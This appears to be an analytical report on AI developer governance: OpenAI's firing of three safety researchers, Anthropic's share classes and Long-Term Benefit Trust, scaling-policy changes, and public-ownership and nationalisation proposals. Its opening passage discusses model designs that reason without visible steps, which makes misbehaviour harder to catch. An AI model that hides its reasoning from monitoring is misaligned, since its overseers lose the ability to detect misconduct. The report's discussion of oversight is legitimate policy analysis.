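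The three had been pressing OpenAI not to adopt designs that let a model reason without writing down its steps, because reading those steps is one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used such a design. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had exchanged messages with Balesni and Korbak on the encrypted app Signal. Greenblatt denies passing any confidential information to reporters.

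OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, but gave no details. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

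The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Managers told Wang she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

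Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have legal reasons not to, and a company can have a justified complaint against an inconvenient critic. But whoever is right, employees who cannot tell what the three did wrong cannot be sure that reporting a danger is safe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups.

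On 8 October the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and other overseers. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety assessors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and suggests watching whether it sets clear rules for contact with outsiders. OpenAI has since described a trial in which researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

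### The delayed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and expected to complete it this year. It has postponed the listing until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and has not set a date. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed too little interest.

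Revenue has also fallen short of OpenAI's internal target. At the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below the target and no higher than two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). On 3 December Greg Brockman told staff that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months, because a public company's business figures would face closer scrutiny. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, quotes Brockman as saying that two years in AI is like an eternity.

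The memo is an early sign of the short-termism that AI developers had mostly avoided. It covers most projects, and it is unclear from the reports whether safety work, which rarely produces returns that quickly, is exempt.

The listing could also affect the Foundation's control, which rests on special shares that its directors may choose to give up. They would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any loss of the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so the attorney general would probably have to go to court to stop them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's voting rights and the committee's contract will both survive the listing. OpenAI will have to describe the rights attached to each class of shares in its prospectus.

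## Can Anthropic's trust and founders keep safety ahead of shareholders?

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has already told investors what rights each type of its shares carries. Its founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, sold the public a claim on future profits and kept nearly all the power for themselves and a trust. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company warned investors that this structure had no direct precedent among listed companies and that the founders' and the trust's interests might differ from those of investors.

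### Five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None on ordinary matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of general votes |
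| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on a few special matters |

General votes decide shareholder proposals and elect the other three directors. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express, so any four can direct the Class F share. That share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Partners' Class N shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer.

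Class E is the most unusual of the five classes. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives staff who will donate their money more say than staff who will keep it, though their charities also gain when the share price rises.

Outside shareholders have very little power to override the founders and the Trust. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market would still lose any general vote to four founders voting together, and could not remove a director chosen by the Trust. The hostile buyer in Hart and Zingales' account of amoral drift would therefore be unable to take control. Their remedy, a shareholder vote on policy, also fails here, because nobody feels responsible for a vote that cannot decide anything.

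The founders' control can expire. A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", and the Class F share starts to expire once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. After that, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms so that nobody can replace the whole board in one year. The Trust would then have more power in the company than any other single party.

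### Who are the trustees?

The Trust has five seats. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four members: Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs it and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist who has advised the US government on defence. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

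Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). They are therefore in roughly the same position as the managers of mutual savings banks, who had little to gain from risky bets. Cuéllar's move weakens the comparison, because a trustee who might later want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its management. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favours as a trustee. Banning such moves for a few years after trustees step down would remove the doubt and have few drawbacks.

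The Trust appoints new trustees, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier calls the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance so far and "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

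The trustees' expertise matters as well as their character. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the present four has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did make his career in the field, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, which matters more as founders leave and the Trust's influence grows. The board's safety and risk committee has a similar make-up. Its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

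The trustees also have few people to answer to. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who drafted the Trust, describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve an aim and not for the benefit of named people. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can take careless trustees to court. Humanity, the intended beneficiary of this one, has no such right, and the trustees have no equivalent of the attorneys general who can enforce OpenAI's written promises. Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the company had not disclosed the rules that bind the Trust.

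### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model better than anything its rivals sell. The four directors chosen by the Trust want two more months of tests, and the founders want to release the model now.

The first difficulty is that the board may not get to decide whether a model is released. Under Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision, then had to share it with the board and the Trust "before moving forward", according to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This gave the directors advance notice but no right of approval. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that managers must defer to the board on a release. OpenAI's written terms are clearer, since they let its safety committee halt a release.

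If the four directors chosen by the trustees insist on a vote anyway, they can outvote the other three, two of whom are Dario and Daniela Amodei. A Delaware company's board has authority over its managers, so the four could order the delay and, as a last resort, dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The trustees could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because they act only through the directors they choose. They could, however, replace any of the four who backed down.

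The founders could not remove those four directors, since their 50.1% does not count when the Trust's seats are filled. They could try to persuade the trustees to choose different directors. If that failed, they could dissolve the Trust. This requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*.

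Unanimity protects the Trust because a single founder who sided with the trustees could save it, even though that founder would lose an ordinary vote inside Founder LLC six to one. But a founder who resigned in protest would leave Founder LLC. If unanimity then required only the remaining six to agree, resigning would help the people the founder opposed.

The shareholder vote is harder to predict. According to figures in Financial Express, the founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or between 9% and 10% of the company. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, nearly 12% of the company's $2 trillion value on its first day of trading. Together, the founders and employees own about a fifth of the company, if the estimate excludes the founders' stakes. Their share of the votes would be larger, because Google's and Amazon's shares do not carry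 votes. Much would still depend on how the Class F and Class E shares count in the vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School reaches the same conclusion. He told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for a couple of months, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". He expects the share price to fall when Anthropic makes a safety decision that costs it money, which would hurt staff as well as outside investors. Non-founder employees could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

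The Trust might still win a short dispute. Listed companies usually need weeks to call a shareholder vote, so much of the two months would pass before this one took place. The founders would also have to explain to customers, recruits and the press why they were abolishing their own safety body to release a model it considered dangerous. It therefore makes more sense for the founders to threaten to dissolve the Trust than to do so over one delay. But the threat can still work if it leads the trustees to choose directors who will never start such a dispute.

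The founders also have leverage that isn't in any legal document. They and their senior researchers could leave, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. The trustees would then control a company without the people who knew how to build its models.

### Can guardians do too much?

The usual fear is that trustees will be too weak, but EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which summarises a 2026 legal paper, raises the fear that they will be too powerful. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors who chose their own successors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the brand would stop renewing its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever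 overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

The paper's other example is the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman, after which several of the company's most safety-minded researchers left to found competitors. It concludes that guardians whom investors cannot remove may harm their own mission as well as the investors. It praises what it calls Anthropic's "kill switch", which at the time let a large majority of shareholders end the Trust, because trustees who know they can lose their jobs will be less likely to overreach.

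This lesson rests on only two companies. The switch also discourages trustees from picking necessary fights, not just foolish ones. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected to the switch early in the Trust's history because Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

Before the listing, investors could have ended the Trust by themselves if enough of them agreed. Now they also need every founder to agree. This is probably the listing's most important effect on Anthropic's governance, since new shareholders with no interest in the mission cannot abolish the Trust that protects it on their own. The change does not make the trustees any safer from a united group of founders whose staff support them.

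Keeping safety ahead of shareholders therefore depends heavily on the founders' good intentions. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. The share structure makes the promise to take as long as necessary more believable than it would be from most chief executives, because no outside shareholder can dismiss Amodei for keeping it. Outside shareholders also cannot dismiss him for breaking it, and the promise is not among the legal rights attached to any share.

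### The scaling policy

Before the listing, Anthropic's main public limit on itself was its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low, even if its rivals went ahead.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its safety policy, which dropped the promise to stop even if its rivals continued. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still allows for a delay if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and thinks the danger is serious.

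The reason is respectable, since the lone Careful lab in the two-lab example faced the same problem. A company could decide in good faith that a promise to stop alone was a mistake. But the same reasoning would also appeal to a company that simply did not want to lose customers. It applies equally well to every developer, and if they all adopt it, none of them will stop.

The change matters for the Trust too. With a written rule, a director can ask whether the safeguards are ready and insist on a delay if they aren't. When the policy rests on judgement, the same director has to argue with people who know the models far better. An earlier critique on an effective altruism forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, had already complained that Anthropic never made clear how it would decide to halt. The 2025 policy required the company to consult the Trust about changes, so the trustees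 could object, but if the company ignored them, their only recourse was to change the directors.

The prospectus takes the same position as the new policy. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but expects any slowdown in development to involve the whole industry. The November training delay went a little further than that.

### Do the structures change what companies do?

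*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) is the broadest attempt to check AI companies' governance against their conduct. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. It compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all say they want to benefit humanity but have very different legal forms. Google's parent, for example, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque describes each structure, examines the company's practices under it, and looks for ways to make the company keep its word.

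The companies have different legal forms, and OpenAI's has changed over time, so if legal form made a large difference, comparing them should show it. Lévesque finds that the companies organise themselves differently but converge on commercial goals, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", and attributes this to the pressure to keep raising money.

Three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal form from other differences between them. Google has the most conventional structure but also the largest profits from other businesses, so it might be able to afford caution that a start-up with a better charter could not. Selection could also produce the same pattern, because a developer whose trustees regularly gave up revenue would probably fall behind and be left out of a study of leading AI companies. The finding would still be correct, but the reason would be that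 companies constrained by their structure had fallen behind competitors, not that the structure had no influence.

The word "any" also goes too far, unless caution that helps the brand counts as financial interest. Anthropic held back its Mythos model and refused the Pentagon some uses of its models. It also told investors that it had chosen not to build commercially attractive image and video generators, to keep computing power for research and safety. Each decision could have had a business motive. For example, a company that is short of chips and sells mainly to businesses might skip video anyway. But Anthropic gave up short-term revenue each time.

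Other conduct by Anthropic supports Lévesque. In December, podcast host Rob Wiblin criticised the company for quietly circulating a draft federal law. According to his *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the draft would let the government halt a training run only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a single court in Washington, and the order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, whereas the proposal in Amodei's November essay would leave states free to go further in most areas. After its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic may fear that officials would misuse a broader power to stop it. But a developer that thinks its own restraint is useless without the industry's has a strong reason to want an effective outside power to halt training.

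We can't learn much about the Trust from these episodes, because nobody has reported the trustees and the founders disagreeing about any of them. Stavros Gadinis, a corporate law scholar at Berkeley, told NPR that the two were aligned when Anthropic delayed Mythos and that the company felt at the time it was "leading the pack". The founders might well have made the same decisions without the Trust.

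One delay would be weak evidence that Anthropic's Trust works, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that founders like Anthropic's would delay a dangerous model 60% of the time without a working Trust and 70% of the time with one. Someone who thought it equally likely that the Trust works or does nothing should raise their estimate that it works only from 50% to 54% after seeing one delay. A delay that the founders had openly opposed would be stronger evidence. If that would happen 5% of the time when the Trust does nothing and 50% of the time when it works, the estimate should rise from 50% to 91%.

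The best evidence would therefore be a delay that the founders did not want, or one that Anthropic accepted while it was behind its rivals. A trustee's refusal to reappoint a director who had approved a hasty release would also count. Such evidence may never appear even if the Trust works, because founders who expect to lose a vote will change their plans beforehand. Outsiders would learn of that influence only if someone described it. OpenAI's safety committee has conflicts of interest, but its chair has at least testified in court that it asked for two delays. No trustee has given a comparable account of Anthropic.

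Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, a summary of the study, expects the incentive to put mission above profit to weaken further after the listings. But going public could also help a little. The summary notes that securities law will require more openness, and that campaigners can buy shares and use the rights that come with them. At Anthropic they cannot outvote the founders, but they can question the company publicly. They could start by asking whether the trustees have ever requested a delay and, if so, what happened.

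## Would public ownership change what AI developers do?

Anthropic's outside shareholders can question the company but cannot outvote its founders. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to hold half the stock of every large AI company and half the seats on its board. Other proposals would give the public a small stake without votes, nationalize the leading labs, or fund public models that compete with private ones. The proposals differ in who receives the profit and who makes the decisions, so they would affect a developer's incentive to hurry differently.

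### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would put a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the free-market think tank American Action Forum. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with sales of $200 million or more a year from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, so it would reach far beyond the frontier developers.

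The shares would go into a fund that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders expected to be worth $7 trillion. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress. No more than four could come from one party, and one would have to be an expert in AI safety. The fund would also choose directors for each company's board, who would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Shareholders could not sue these directors, or any other director who voted with them, for doing so. These rules go much further than the law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors put revenue first once they have weighed the alternatives.

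With half of a board's seats, however, the public's directors could block motions but not pass them alone. Because a tied motion fails, they could stop anything that needs the board's approval, such as a merger. But they would need a vote from the other half to halt a model's release, since under Anthropic's 2025 policy managers decided on releases and then told the board. Congress could fix this by requiring the board's consent for every frontier release.

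The tax would also apply proportionally to every class of share. Anthropic's Trust elects a majority of the directors through a single share, and a literal reading of the bill would create a second, publicly owned share alongside it. The bill could then weaken the one body at Anthropic that has no financial interest in developing AI quickly.

Public ownership might slow AI development more by making it harder for companies to raise money than through the public's votes as a shareholder. According to the American Action Forum, the public's stake would stay fixed at 50%, so a company that later sold new shares to investors would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the fund owns half, and the company sells investors $10 billion of new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10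 billion. That leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. Frontier developers would probably raise less money on these terms, or borrow more. A developer with less money would train smaller models or train them later, but it would also have less to spend on safety.

Google might face more pressure than it does now. Under the proposal described in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations, and the AI company could not belong to a business of another kind. Google's AI arm would lose the search and advertising profits that now let it spend without asking investors, and would have to raise outside money as Anthropic does.

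The public's income would be hard to collect. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. Because the fund could not sell its shares, the money would have to come from company dividends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged this and conceded that many AI companies make no profit. Anthropic has told shareholders to expect no dividends. If the fund held half of Anthropic at its $2 trillion value on the first day of trading, a 5% payout would require $50 billion in dividends. Every share earns the same dividend, so the private owners would have to receive another $50 billion. The $100 billion total is more than Anthropic's revenue for a year at October's pace.

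The bill puts into practice a framework by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. But it departs from their suggestion, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, to sell some of the shares regularly.

The courts might block the bill before it had any effect. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality, but it doesn't say on what grounds. The most likely ground is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Opponents could also argue that a levy on shares is a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population.

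Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend taxes paid in stock by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells because shells were ordinary articles of commerce. But Maryland took only a tenth of the empty shells and got no vote in the oyster business.

### Five per cent and no vote

OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. In July the Financial Times reported that it had offered the government 5% of its shares, then worth $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Sam Altman wanted every leading American lab to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% came to about $125 for each American, so a fund that paid out a twentieth of that each year would send everyone about $6.

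In June, President Trump spoke of the public becoming "a partner" in AI companies and said a stake in OpenAI "could be a beautiful thing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). He later told TIME "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

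The Trump administration has already announced 43 deals involving shares or the right to buy them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. In the biggest, it took a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, with no seat on the board. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal with AI companies to take a similar form, with non-voting shares or a contract for part of the revenue, which a later administration could quietly cancel.

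The precedents Altman and Sanders favour, the Alaska and Norway funds, are both closer to the OpenAI offer than to the Sanders bill. Alaska invests part of its oil income in a broad portfolio and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Norway's fund uses the country's oil money to buy small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. It votes at their annual meetings and excludes some companies, such as tobacco makers, but it may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company, so it runs none of them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Leddy that both funds began with income from resources the state already owned or controlled. An AI developer with such a fund as a shareholder would be in much the same position as if it had another pension fund.

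### Sharing the windfall

The Windfall Clause that Seger and colleagues describe would have companies share profits without transferring ownership. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020 that companies sign it early, while enormous profits still look unlikely and the promise costs them little. The portion of profits a company gave away would rise with its earnings.

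Suppose a clause took nothing from a company's profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company earning $100 billion would give nothing. A company earning $2 trillion would give about $171 billion and keep more than 90% of its profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so signing would have cost it nothing and would not have changed its incentive to cut short a safety test.

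A larger share, taken from the first dollar, would do a little more. In the example of the two labs, going Fast raises a lab's profit by 30 and harms outsiders by 50. Let every lab hand over a fraction t of its profit to the public. A lab that cares only about money still races, because 80(1 − t) is more than 50(1 − t) for any t below 1. A lab that gives outsiders' losses a weight w is in a different position, because the sharing shrinks its gain and leaves the harm as large as before. It chooses Careful when

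50w > 30(1 − t).

If speed also brings in 40 of new money, the public receives part of it, and a lab that cares about outsiders counts that part as a benefit. The lab then chooses Careful when 50w > 70(1 − t) + 40tw.

| Share of profit that goes to the public (t) | Weight on outside harm needed if speed only moves profit | Weight needed if speed also adds 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.6 | above 1.4 |
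| 5% | above 0.57 | above 1.39 |
| 50% | above 0.3 | above 1.17 |

OpenAI's 5% would hardly change these thresholds. A half share could make a real difference to a company whose leaders already care somewhat, if speed mostly takes customers from rivals. If speed also brings in new money, a lab would race at any weight up to 1, even after giving up half its profit. A passive stake spreads the money from AI more widely, which may be reason enough to want one, but it is unlikely to make labs much more cautious.

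### When the regulator owns shares

A public stake also changes the government's incentives. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, told Chalfant (*Government stakes in AI*, 2026) that a stake would create a "built-in conflict of interest" whenever the government considered a rule that might reduce the profits of a company it partly owned.

The size of the conflict depends on how officials weigh harm. Suppose a safety rule would cut AI companies' profits by $100 billion a year and spare the public $120 billion of harm, so it is worth having. The lost profits show up in the budget, while the harm is uncertain and spread thinly across millions of people, so officials may give a dollar of harm less weight than a dollar of lost profit.

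Without a stake in the companies, the Treasury loses only the 21% corporate tax on their lost profit, or $21 billion. Officials will pass the rule if they count a dollar of harm as at least 18 cents. If the state also owns half of the companies, it loses half of the remaining $79 billion, which brings its total loss to $60.5 billion. Officials will then pass the rule only if they count a dollar of harm as more than 50 cents. Taxes already give every government some of this conflict of interest, but owning half of the companies nearly triples the Treasury's loss.

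Voters would have the same conflict. If every American received $1,000 a year from the fund, a rule that lowered AI share prices by 10% would cut each payment by about $100. Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's governorship in 2018 after promising larger dividends, and a candidate who promised smaller ones to make AI safer would have a difficult campaign.

The United States has already made one agency both promote and regulate a dangerous technology. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics complained for years that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and made a separate regulator responsible for safety. Hausman thought that regulator's strictness was essential to the good record of privately owned reactors.

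In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue that the conflict would outweigh the benefits. They expect the fund's managers to support Nvidia's chip sales as keenly as any private investor would, and they say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate. They also suspect that AI billionaires accept the idea because they expect favorable policy to be worth more to them than the stock they give up. OpenAI's offer did become public only days after Washington delayed its GPT-5.6 model, though the company had first raised the idea more than a year earlier. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax the companies and influence the technology by other means.

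Norway avoids much of this conflict of interest because its fund may not invest in Norwegian companies, so it owns little that Norway regulates. An American AI fund would hold a half stake in companies that the federal government regulates, buys from and sometimes investigates. The Sanders bill would require the fund's directors to put public safety above profit, but no such requirement could bind Congress, the president or the voters who receive the payments.

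The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rival companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's directors all pursue the same goals. If the ban did work, it would remove a large advantage of public ownership, because an owner with equal stakes in every lab could otherwise ask all of them to wait.

A golden share gives its holder a veto but no profit, so it would separate the government's role in safety from the public's income from AI. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for a golden share that governments could use when public safety was at risk. The Trump administration already holds one in U.S. Steel and used it to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, according to the R Street Institute, which opposes government stakes. Officials will evidently use a veto for purposes other than safety, such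 as protecting local jobs. A veto over AI releases would still have a useful limit, because a president who wanted companies to go faster could decline to use it but could not use it to force a release.

People outside the United States would get neither the money nor the votes. Internazionale's *L’impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026) makes this objection to both Altman and Sanders. Companies could move their data centres abroad and use other people's land, water and electricity, while the profits still went to American households. A fund that answered only to Americans would have no financial reason to prevent harm to anyone else.

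Sanders no longer relies on public ownership alone. In a Senate speech in December he called AI a national emergency. In January he intends to revive a bill that would suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### Nationalising the labs

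Full state ownership would end the split between public and private directors. In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?*, a reply in The Business Times that disagrees with them, summarises their reasons. They argue that the most advanced systems could help someone attack a power grid or design a lethal pathogen, and that states already control nuclear technology because it has both peaceful and military uses. They also argue that a handful of companies could turn their economic position into political power, and that the public deserves a return because public money paid for much of the research behind AI.

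Ackerman (2026) has since made the case for public ownership more bluntly in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

These arguments support different policies. Public funding of the science is a reason to share the profits, which a tax could do. The danger of misuse is a reason for control. The worry about power doesn't clearly support nationalisation, which would move the power of a few companies into one government. In a passage quoted by the R Street Institute, Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, warns that a state monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Trump's adviser David Sacks has also warned against "Central Government AI". Trusting the present government with this power is not enough, because later governments would inherit it.

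One practical objection, made in The Business Times, is that models have already spread too widely. Inspectors can guard uranium, but thousands of researchers know how to build AI, and anyone can download Chinese models. This is right about existing models but weaker for the next ones, because training a frontier model still takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. The article accepts that the nuclear comparison fits best at the frontier, and mainly opposes nationalising the chip makers and small software companies below it.

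The other objection is that state-run labs would be slower and their models less capable. For someone who worries that AI is being developed too quickly, that is an argument for nationalisation. It counts against nationalisation only if someone else would then reach the same dangerous capabilities first, which makes rivalry between states relevant.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders went further in August than they had in June, proposing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the two companies become national laboratories if investors lose faith in them. Public bodies would run the data centres separately, much as they run water or electricity. Staff would receive civil-service pay. The laboratories would cooperate instead of "perpetually dueling" over ever larger training runs, and the government would limit those runs according to their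 cost and public benefit.

Public ownership would remove most of the pressures that now hurry developers, including investors, staff shareholdings and customers who switch to better models, but only at the labs the state took over. If Google, Meta and xAI stayed private, the national laboratories would have to race them while paying public salaries, and could lose their best researchers to jobs at several times the pay. Schneier and Sanders say that dissatisfied staff can go elsewhere, and they doubt that private labs can keep paying so much.

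Their condition has not been met either. Investors still value both companies very highly, and buying them at recent valuations would cost a government about $3 trillion, roughly ten times what the Apollo programme cost in today's money.

State ownership also has a mixed record on haste and safety. The Manhattan Project, a government monopoly with no investors, raced to build the atomic bomb for fear that Germany would build one first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the project continued. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the publicly owned power company that Kim offers as a model for AI, had no shareholders but still needed an outside regulator. It shut all five of its working reactors in 1985 because of safety problems, and one did not restart until 2007.

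The effect of public ownership depends largely on why a state takes over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* links the prospect of nationalization to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and predicts that the outcome will depend on each government's view of the risks and on sudden leaps in AI's abilities. A government that seized a lab because its models had become decisive in war would have a strong reason to improve them quickly.

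### Switzerland's public model

A government can also build its own model and leave private companies alone. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a model called Apertus. It has no shareholders and earns no profit. Public institutions decide what goes into it, and they were not racing competitors to release it.

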